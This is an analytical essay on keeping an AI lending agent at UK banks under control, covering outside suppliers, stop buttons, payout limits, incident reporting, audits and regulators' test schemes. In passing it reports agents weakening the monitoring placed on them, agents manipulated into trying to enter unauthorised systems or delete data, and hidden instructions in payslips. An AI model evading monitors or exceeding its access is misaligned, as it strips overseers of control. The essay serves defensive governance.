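A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). If several lenders depend on one model, an outage could stop them all at once, and the courier could not apply elsewhere. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that developments in AI are deepening connections across the financial system through common technologies and providers. No single bank can fix this shared dependence, which is the main argument for regulators to supervise some suppliers directly.

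In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical third parties. The regulators' rules for those suppliers, in force since January 2025, require them to test their resilience, report incidents and assess themselves every year. But in January 2026, when the Treasury Committee called for AI and cloud providers to be designated, the Treasury had not designated any companies.

The EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities published their first list of critical suppliers under DORA in November 2025. The 19 suppliers include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which sell access to language models among many other services. The list does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company that mainly develops models. Neither the Treasury nor the EU authorities appear to have designated such a company since.

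Designating a supplier as critical would be of limited help to the banks. An EU overseer can inspect a critical supplier and recommend improvements, but it does not certify that the supplier's model reads payslips correctly, and each bank remains responsible for its own lending.

In its October paper, which covers operational resilience, the FCA warns of a risk of "overreliance" on AI providers, Insurance Post reports. The FCA had already found, in work with about 140 firms during 2025, that they struggled to assess whether suppliers' AI activities fitted their own risk frameworks, according to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026). In LawFuel, lawyers at Latham & Watkins advise firms to be ready to show how they meet the October paper's expectations. A bank's best evidence that it is not over-reliant on a supplier is probably a dated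 record showing that it carried on lending for a day without that supplier. After the TSB case, it should not rely on the supplier's assurances instead.

### The agent approves loans it should refuse

Suppose the credit bureau changes the format of its files at 09:00 on a Monday. The tool that reads the files starts ignoring missed payments, so applicants with bad debts look reliable. The loan agent normally approves 60% of the UK bank's applicants, or about 200 a day. It now approves 95%, which adds about 115 loans a day that it should have refused, while every system remains available and customers are happy.

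Ordinary code could count the agent's approvals in each block of 50 decisions. Normally there are about 30. If the alarm is set at 42 approvals, chance alone will trigger it about once every two years, but a fault that raises the approval rate to 95% will almost certainly trigger it in the first full block. A block takes about three and a half hours, during which the faulty agent would approve about 18 loans that it should refuse. If the fault starts partway through a block, the agent may approve about 30 such loans before the alarm goes off. If the bank relied on a monthly report, the agent could approve 3,500 of them.

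The person on duty should first remove the agent's permission to pay out loans. This takes effect in the payment system, whatever the agent is doing. The agent can keep collecting documents while engineers investigate, so applicants lose less time than if the bank switched everything off.

How many of the 18 loans the bank can still prevent depends on what it has already done with them:

- **Approved, but the bank has not signed the agreement.** Staff can reassess the application and apologise for the delay.
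- **The bank and the customer have both signed.** The bank may be bound to pay, so it has to contact the customer before it holds anything back.
- **The bank has paid.** The customer may already have spent the money. The bank can reassess what they can afford, freeze interest or agree a slower repayment plan, but it cannot undo the loan.

A bank that signs and pays within minutes will find that it has already paid most of the 18 loans. If it instead signs each morning for the previous day's approvals, after the overnight checks, it will have paid none of them. The customer waits up to a day longer, which seems reasonable for a loan they will repay over two years.

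The old scorecard would be a bad fallback here if it uses the same credit files, because it would also rate people with missed payments as good borrowers. Until engineers know the cause, staff have to decide the cases or applicants have to wait. A plan therefore needs different fallbacks for different kinds of failure.

Engineers repair the tool, rerun the stored applications and use the traces to find every decision made since the format change. The bank could then restart the agent on a small share of applications, as it did at launch. The person who approves the restart should not be the one with the monthly lending target.

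The bank can rehearse on a copy of the agent, with invented applicants and the same payment controls set so that no money moves. An honest record might look like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | Testers start sending credit files without the missed payments, two a minute |
| 10:25 | The alarm goes off |
| 10:41 | The duty manager removes the agent's payout permission |
| 10:42 | The payment system rejects one test payout but accepts another from a retry queue, which uses an old login |
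| 11:05 | Engineers disable the old login, and further test payouts fail |
| 12:30 | Staff have a full list of the approvals since 10:00 |

The duty manager took 16 minutes to act, and the payouts continued for another 24 minutes. The rehearsal found a fault that would have let the retry queue keep paying after everyone believed the payouts had stopped. A regulator should trust this record more than one that shows no problems, especially if the bank repeated the test a month later and the retry queue made no payments.

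### What a stop button leaves out

A screenshot of a stop button shows only that the button exists. As the retry queue showed, the button may not stop everything that acts for the agent. Work can continue in scheduled jobs, in copies of the agent, or in another company's agent that has been passed a task. The bank therefore needs to list every login and queue the agent uses and test that each one stops.

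The button must also work without the agent's cooperation. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring placed on them. AISI reported in December that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Neither finding concerned a lending agent, and a narrow agent with a few tools has much less opportunity to interfere. But the Bank of England draws a similar lesson for the whole system in its November report, writing that recent incidents have illustrated how difficult it is to control both individual agents and groups of them.

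This is a good reason to put the stop in the payment system and the permissions database, where the agent has no access. A technologist's blog post, *Should organisations build their own AI kill switches?* (Hemingway, 2026), also advises keeping controls outside the agent's reasoning and designing them for rapid intervention. The monitoring needs the same protection, because an agent that can edit an alarm might stop it from going off.

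People may also hesitate to stop the agent. If stopping it leaves 330 applicants a day without a decision, a manager who is only fairly sure that something is wrong will want to wait for more data. A working fallback makes it easier to act, and so does a written rule that the duty manager may stop the agent without asking anyone and that nobody will blame them for a false alarm. The bank could show a regulator the last few times somebody used this power, including the times when nothing was wrong.

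### Limits that the agent cannot change

The bank does not have to detect a harmful action that the agent cannot take. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the FCA published a page on frontier AI and cyber resilience on 2 September. The page uses "harness engineering" to mean the environment, controls and processes around a model. It includes observations from firms, among them limits on what a model may do and human approval for higher-risk actions. The page does not create new FCA expectations.

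Freshfields describes similar steps at financial institutions. Some give each agent its own identifier, restrict its contact with outside systems unless a person approves, and control its financial transactions, particularly those involving customers' money. A separate identifier lets the bank stop the loan agent without disabling a shared login and stopping everything else that uses it.

A spending cap works well against a sudden surge in lending but is slow to stop a smaller rise. The UK bank normally lends about £600,000 a day through the agent, if the average loan is £3,000. Suppose fixed code stops all lending at £750,000. If criminals send 1,000 fraudulent applications in an afternoon, the cap limits the damage. But after the credit bureau's format change, the agent would take about 80% of the day to reach the cap, and by then it would have approved 92 of the day's 115 bad loans. A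 cap low enough to catch this fault early would also stop lending on an ordinary busy day, so the bank needs the alarm on approvals as well as the cap.

Delays help with more kinds of failure, because they give every other control time to work. The bank could let the agent do anything staff can reverse within a day, such as requesting a document or preparing an agreement, and leave the irreversible steps to fixed code or a person. A delay is easier to defend for loans than for blocking a stolen card, where waiting an hour could do more harm than a wrong decision.

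To show that these limits hold, testers can, for example, instruct the agent to pay an account that does not belong to the applicant and record the payment system's refusal. Unlike most test results, this evidence stays valid when the supplier changes the model, as long as nobody changes the limits.

### The trading precedent

Investment firms have long used algorithms that place orders by themselves, and a faulty one can lose millions before anyone notices. Trading is therefore the closest precedent for an agent that moves money. Under EU rules that took effect in 2018, and which the UK kept when it left, a firm has to:

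- test an algorithm before use and first release it within set limits;
- block orders that exceed limits on price, value or volume;
- monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event;
- have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders;
- assess its own systems and controls every year, in a report that senior management approves.

A case against the US bank Citigroup shows what can go wrong even when a firm has most of these. On 2 May 2022, a trader at its London securities business meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistyped the order, creating one for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order.

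In May 2024 the FCA fined the business £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. The FCA found that no control would have rejected the whole order. A pop-up warned the trader, who could dismiss it without scrolling through all the alerts. Staff who monitored trading in real time were too slow to escalate what they saw.

The regulators punished the bank for weak controls around a human mistake, not for a faulty algorithm. That makes the case more useful for agents, because the bank could not defend itself by saying that the algorithm had followed its instructions. Having alerts, monitoring and a way to cancel did not help it much either. The lesson for the loan agent's owners is that a limit has to block the action, not just warn someone, and that they need to measure how long staff take to respond.

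Other parts of the trading precedent apply less well to lending. No UK or EU lending rule requires a kill function, so a regulator could not simply cite the trading rules against a lender. A trading firm can cancel its unexecuted orders because it has a list of them, while the loan agent's unfinished cases include letters, phone calls and people waiting for an answer. An order for $444 billion is easy to recognise as a mistake, but an unaffordable loan of £3,000 looks like any other until the borrower misses a payment. Stock exchanges also run their own checks on the orders they receive, whereas nobody outside the bank checks a loan before the money leaves.

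### Telling the regulator

Under DORA, the sister bank must send a first report of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. It must send an interim report within 72 hours of the first, and a final report within a month of the interim one. The bank also needs dated traces and alarm records to write these reports.

The two-day outage would probably be a major incident if personal lending is a critical or important function. It lasts more than 24 hours and could affect more than a tenth of the service's users, and passing two such thresholds is generally enough. The bad approvals are harder to classify. DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. The bureau's format change corrupted the data the agent relied on, so the bank could reasonably treat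 it as an incident. If the language model had simply started assessing people wrongly while every system was intact, the bank could argue that DORA did not apply, but it would be unwise to rely on that argument without telling its supervisor.

The UK bank has a broader duty to tell the FCA about anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know, which would cover both events. The FCA's policy statement PS26/2 contains more specific rules on reporting operational incidents and important suppliers, which are due to take effect in March 2027. The trade publication A-Team Insight considers these rules more demanding because firms will have to use consistent data to show how their resilience frameworks operate under stress, not just that the frameworks exist.

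### The November guidance on cyberattacks

On 19 November, the PRA, the FCA and the Bank of England published draft guidance on cyber resilience. It clarifies how existing rules apply and adds no new ones, according to *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026). The guidance is most relevant to firms that answer to both the PRA and the FCA, such as the UK bank. The consultation closes on 26 February 2027. A separate set of "effective practices" on AI is non-binding and not part of the consultation, according to *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (Financial News, 2026). In October, the FCA received its second-highest monthly number of cyber incident reports in five years.

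In the AI practices, the regulators expect boards to seek assurance that controls are well designed and will work during an incident. This expectation concerns cyberattacks, but a bank would struggle to justify a lower standard for its controls over a lending agent. Katharine Braddick, who heads the PRA, said regulators need confidence that firms can "detect, contain and recover quickly from incidents". The FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury had made much the same point about recovery in a joint statement in May. These statements favour rehearsals over policy documents as evidence, though none of the authorities has specified what a rehearsal for an agent should include.

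The regulators also encourage firms to patch software automatically where they can, because attackers with advanced AI may exploit a flaw within hours or days. Automatic patching conflicts with the careful checks a bank needs before it changes an agent. A patch installed at 02:00 might fix a security flaw in the document reader but also make it drop pages. The bank could install the patch at once, suspend payouts, rerun the 500 stored applications and resume payouts if the results match. If the agent handles 50 applications at a time, the rerun takes about 40 minutes. Few applicants would notice at that hour, and the bank would have a dated record of a successful stop and restart for every patch.

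## How much do audits, certificates and regulators' test schemes count?

The UK bank would have run most of the tests and rehearsals described so far itself, so a supervisor may reasonably ask whether anyone without a stake in the loan agent has checked them. Auditors, certification bodies, the model supplier and the FCA can all contribute, but the people who built the agent can usually see the most of it.

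The table ranks the sources of assurance by independence from whoever built the thing they examine, starting with the least independent.

| Source | What it examines | What it leaves out | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own tests | The whole agent, on the bank's own applications | The inside of the language model | Several rules call for them, but the bank marks its own work |
| The supplier's safety report | The general model, including risks that few others can test for | The bank's prompt, tools and customers | Little for the bank, unless the contract repeats the claims |
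| Internal audit | Whether staff followed the bank's controls | Usually, whether individual decisions were right | Banks must have the function, but a clean report is no defence in itself |
| An outside auditor hired by the bank | Whatever the contract lists | Everything else, and normally the supplier's training | None in itself |
| A certificate | How an organisation manages AI, or how it handles personal data | Whether the agent decides correctly | Some under the GDPR; none specific to lending |
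| A test scheme run with the FCA | One use of AI, in live conditions, for a few months | Later versions and other uses | No general protection from enforcement |

The declaration of conformity that the sister bank will sign under the AI Act belongs in the top row, because the bank assesses itself.

### Audits from inside and outside

The bank employs its internal auditors, but they report to a committee of its board and can see everything the bank has. For the loan agent, they could pick 20 of the year's 39 changes and look for proof that each went through the check the bank's policy requires. If they found that four changes to the prompt went live without a rerun of the stored applications, their report would show the board that staff did not always follow the policy. In SS1/23, the PRA already expects internal audit to assess how well the model risk framework works, so a supervisor may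 well ask for the report.

An outside auditor can bring skills that the internal team lacks. EthicAI's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to an international consultation, argues that an independent assessor has a different perspective from both suppliers and financial firms. EthicAI sells such assessments, but its point is fair. The weakness is that the bank chooses and pays the auditor and decides what the auditor may look at.

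The level of assurance the bank buys also matters. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work, an auditor can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to state a positive conclusion, such as "the payout limit operated effectively from January to June". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and reports only that nothing came to light to suggest otherwise. A busy board member could easily mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance.

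In either case, the auditor needs a precise claim to check, such as "the version released on 1 March misread the income of fewer than 2% of self-employed applicants".

Anyone in the UK can sell an AI audit. In September 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, which identified problems with quality, skills and access to information. The department chose to start with auditors, and planned a group of experts to draft a code of ethics and a skills framework, which could lead to professional certification. It also planned an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. No government-backed qualification for AI auditors appears to exist yet, so the bank has to judge an auditor's competence itself. It could give each candidate 20 old files with known errors and count how many of the errors they find.

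An audit has much more legal weight when a regulator orders it. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act, the FCA or the PRA can require a report from a "skilled person". The regulator appoints or approves this person, and the bank pays. Any company that has provided relevant services to the bank must give the skilled person reasonable help, and the regulator can ask a court to enforce this duty. The duty could apply to the model supplier, although a supplier based in California might contest how far it reaches.

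### What the certificates cover

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI. The organisation needs a policy, named responsibilities, assessments of risks and effects on people, controls over data and suppliers, and a routine for correcting faults. To become certified, it hires a certification body, whose auditors read the documents, then interview staff and inspect samples to see whether the organisation does what it has written down. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

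The auditors do not have to run any loan applications through the agent. A bank whose loan agent misreads the income of 5% of self-employed applicants could still pass the audit if it measures the errors, records them and has a plan to reduce them.

The certificate's scope may also be too narrow. It might cover the group's technology company in London but not the lending department that sets the agent's limits. A supervisor should ask for the scope and for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the organisation adopted and its reasons for leaving others out.

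No UK or EU lending rule requires ISO/IEC 42001, and certification does not create a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. Certification is probably most useful for choosing a supplier. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, describes the audit behind it as "a layer of independent validation" of how an AI provider governs itself.

Certification under the GDPR relates more closely to the loan agent, because it covers particular processing operations, such as the handling of loan applicants' data. An organisation can use an approved certificate as one element in showing that it complies, and the authority must consider the certificate when it decides on a fine. But under Article 42, certification does not reduce the organisation's responsibility for complying, and the regulator keeps all its powers. A bank with a certificate still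 has to correct the courier's recorded income if it is wrong.

Few certification schemes would suit a lender. The first ones the ICO approved, in 2021, covered the disposal of IT equipment, age checks and children's online services. In the EU, the European Data Protection Board approved a broader scheme, Europrivacy, in 2022. A GDPR certificate lasts up to three years. The loan agent would change about 117 times in three years, so a regulator would want to know which version the certifier assessed.

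### What the supplier publishes

Developers of leading language models publish safety reports, often called system cards or model cards. These typically describe tests of whether the model can help with cyberattacks or weapons, how often it deceives users, and how it responds to harmful requests. Developers have far more access to their models than customers do, and sometimes invite outsiders to test them before release.

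A lender can use such a report to decide what to test. If the supplier found that the model sometimes reports reading a file it never opened, the lender should test its loan agent for the same fault. But the report will rarely cover British payslips. The FSB says these documents are generally not tailored to finance, and warns that they may explain how a supplier built a model without showing a financial firm how to integrate it safely.

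A published report is also seldom a promise to the bank, so a bank that depends on a particular claim should ask the supplier to repeat it in the contract as a warranty. The FSB lists warranties and indemnities among the ways to compensate for limited transparency. They may let the bank recover money but will not help an applicant it has refused.

### What an auditor cannot inspect

A bank or its auditor can usually send inputs to a supplier's model and read its outputs, but they usually can't inspect the training data, the supplier's internal test results or the numbers that make up the model. Respondents in the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) complained that suppliers may be unable or unwilling to disclose their algorithms, known biases in the training data or margins of error. Some said firms therefore tend to use only models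 they built themselves. That seems to conflict with the Cambridge survey, in which outside models were common.

Without seeing inside the model, the bank can still measure how often the loan agent misreads income. Outside tests are much weaker at finding behaviour that only a rare input triggers, and they cannot show whether the supplier trained the model on a public test that it now passes.

One remedy is a contractual right to audit. For critical or important functions, DORA requires the sister bank's contract to give the bank, its auditor and its supervisor unrestricted rights to inspect the supplier. The parties can agree on other forms of assurance if inspections would affect other customers' rights. Suppliers reasonably object that if 1,000 financial firms each sent auditors for three days a year, a supplier would host about 12 audits on an average working day. Each visitor with access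 to the model would also add to the risk of theft. A small bank may struggle to obtain audit rights, and its auditors could spend three days in a data centre without learning anything about how the model reads a bank statement.

Shared testing would avoid the queue. The FSB suggests pooled audits, in which several firms use one auditor. If 30 banks split a bill of £600,000, each would pay £20,000 for work it might not have bought alone. Some respondents to the FCA wanted the regulator to go further and arrange standard benchmarks, with anonymised figures showing how similar systems perform. That would help the head of retail lending, who can't tell whether a 1% error rate is good or bad. One objection is that suppliers would tune their models to a known test. Another is that a fault the shared auditor missed would go undetected at all 30 banks. A pooled audit also covers the model the banks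 share, but not each bank's own prompt and tools.

The PRA and the European Banking Authority allow banks to use certificates and pooled audits to oversee suppliers. But for important services, they expect banks not to rely on these alone over time.

If regulators oversaw suppliers directly, they could use legal powers that no bank has. But the existing regimes for critical suppliers concentrate on resilience, and a bank might assume that a supervised supplier has been approved. Regulators would also need tools and staff. According to the FSB, the Bank for International Settlements is working with the FCA and the Hong Kong and Saudi authorities on Project Noor, a prototype that would let supervisors examine firms' AI models for themselves. Its methods show which factors influenced a decision, which suits a credit model with a fixed list of inputs better than an agent that takes 30 steps.

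If a firm cannot get enough assurance from these sources, the FSB expects it to add its own controls, such as more testing before launch, closer human oversight, or starting with less important tasks. If those controls do not bring the risk within the firm's limits, the firm may decide not to use the model. After the TSB case, a manager who relied on a supplier's certificate without adding such controls would be in a weak position.

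### The FCA's two test schemes

The FCA runs the Supercharged Sandbox for firms that are still experimenting with AI. It gives them computing power and software from the chipmaker Nvidia. AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to try a system in the market.

The FCA proposed AI Live Testing in April 2025 and received 67 responses, 15 of them from regulated firms. Respondents asked whether a system needs 90% or 95% accuracy, and whether it must match human staff or clearly outperform them. The feedback statement summarises the responses without setting out the FCA's views, so it contains no answer to these questions.

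Firms apply to take part in the FCA's live AI testing. The FCA planned two cohorts of about five to ten firms each, and was prepared to accept more depending on the range of uses and how well they represented the industry. The first cohort began work in October 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo and Santander, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing*. That cohort's subjects included debt resolution and financial advice.

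The eight members of the second cohort are Barclays, Lloyds, UBS, Experian, Aereve, Coadjute, GoCardless and Palindrome. Retail Banker International (2026) reports that they began testing in April 2026, in controlled live conditions with real customers. Their uses include payments by agents, credit score information for consumers and money laundering checks. None of the published examples is an agent that decides whether to lend.

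Advai, a British company that tests AI systems, supports the scheme, so participants get a technical view from a tester they did not pick. The resulting evidence is more independent than that from an ordinary paid audit, but it covers only one system over a few months.

The second cohort is due to finish by the end of 2026, and the FCA (2026) plans to publish the promised evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. The examples in the FCA's October paper spread some of the lessons from both schemes to other firms, but an evaluation could also compare what participants expected with what happened to their customers.

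Taking part in the scheme does not appear to protect a firm from enforcement. A few respondents asked for a safe harbour, under which firms that shared their findings, including failures, would receive "proportionate regulatory comfort". The FCA replied only that it would consider respondents' suggestions. Even if the FCA kept the scheme separate from supervision, as respondents also wanted, the UK bank would still have a general duty to tell the regulator about serious problems. If a bank found a fault during the scheme and left it in place, it would also be easy to prove that the bank had known about the fault.

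The FCA already offers narrower protection through individual written guidance. Under its Handbook, if a firm follows the guidance in the circumstances it describes, the FCA will treat the firm as having complied with the part of the rule that the guidance covers. The guidance does not bind a court or remove customers' rights. For the loan agent, a letter answering one precise question, such as whether monthly reporting by type of applicant is frequent enough, would be worth more than a place in either scheme.

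### What supervisors have been told to ask

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets, published its AI Supervisory Toolkit on 25 May 2026. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) describes it as non-binding and non-prescriptive, and as covering AI systems, including agents, throughout their life. The first of its three layers lists themes for supervisors. An IOSCO speaker said on a podcast by the IA, the trade body for UK investment managers, that these include governance, model risk and what firms disclose to investors about their use of AI. The toolkit also contains sample questions and a separate extract for on-site examinations, according to A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026).

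IOSCO wrote the toolkit for capital markets, so a supervisor would not apply it directly to personal loans. But the FCA is a member of IOSCO and also supervises lenders, so the bank could sensibly rehearse its answers. A manager who needs two weeks to tell an inspector who can change the agent's prompt has given a poor answer.

The FSB addresses banks and insurers as well. It consulted on 12 sound practices in June and published the final version on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FSB added material on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers after the consultation. The final report describes a large life insurer whose testers manipulated AI agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval,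 according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

The practices remain voluntary. GFMA, which represents large financial firms, had objected to turning them into prescriptive rules (GFMA, 2026). That objection has some merit, since a small insurer's email assistant does not need the same controls as a lending agent. But because the practices are voluntary, a bank can show only that it has considered them, not that it has complied with them.

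According to the June version, firms that use agents document each agent's reasoning at every decision point, the data and tools it used, and the final outcome. They watch for agents that open more customer records than a task needs, and investigate reviewers who approve everything. They also set performance thresholds in advance where they can, although the FSB concedes that this is harder for agents and says research on how to assess them is ongoing.

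The agents in the FSB's examples are allowed to do far less than the loan agent. One firm bars its agent from all financial transactions until the firm has done more testing. Another keeps its agents away from financial accounts, legal compliance and customers, all of which the loan agent deals with every day.

Another of the June examples is a bank's AI assistant for small-business loans, which extracted financial data with over 80% accuracy. That may be good enough where credit staff check the proposal. Credit staff do not check most of the applications the loan agent handles, so its managers could not use the figure to defend their own error rate.

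### What is worth paying for

If the UK bank can afford one serious piece of outside work on the loan agent this year, it should probably buy a test on fresh files from self-employed applicants, because that is where it has the least evidence of its own. The tester would choose 1,000 recent applications that the bank's engineers have never used and have two outside underwriters judge each one. If each underwriter spent 15 minutes per file, the work would take 500 hours and cost £40,000 at £80 an hour. If the agent misread ten incomes, the 95% upper limit on its error rate would be about 1.7%, below the bank's 2% threshold. The tester would also need a contract covering the personal data it handled for the bank.

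With more money, the bank could hire specialists to attack the agent by hiding instructions in payslips and to look for ways around its payout limits. Outsiders help because people who build a control tend to test the routes they had already thought of.

An auditor could also check whether the traces are complete by picking 300 loans at random from the payment system and looking for the trace of each. The sample should not come from the agent's log, because a run missing from the log could never be picked. If all 300 traces are there, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of loans without a trace is 1%. The auditor could check refusals the same way, starting from the letters the bank sent.

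The bank should ask the supplier for its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and its safety report, which cost little to obtain. It is harder to justify the bank buying its own certificate, unless its management of AI is so disorganised that preparing for certification would improve it. A GDPR certificate might be worth having for the sister bank if a suitable scheme accepts the loan agent's processing, but it should come after the tests. The bank could also apply if the FCA opens a third round of AI Live Testing, though it should not delay its own work while hoping for a place.

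Whatever kind of assessment the bank buys, the contract should let the tester choose the files, require the report to name the version tested, and set a fee that doesn't depend on the result. The tester should also send the first full draft to the board's audit committee and the lending department at the same time. If that draft lists 31 misread incomes and the final report lists ten, the committee can ask why the other 21 are missing.
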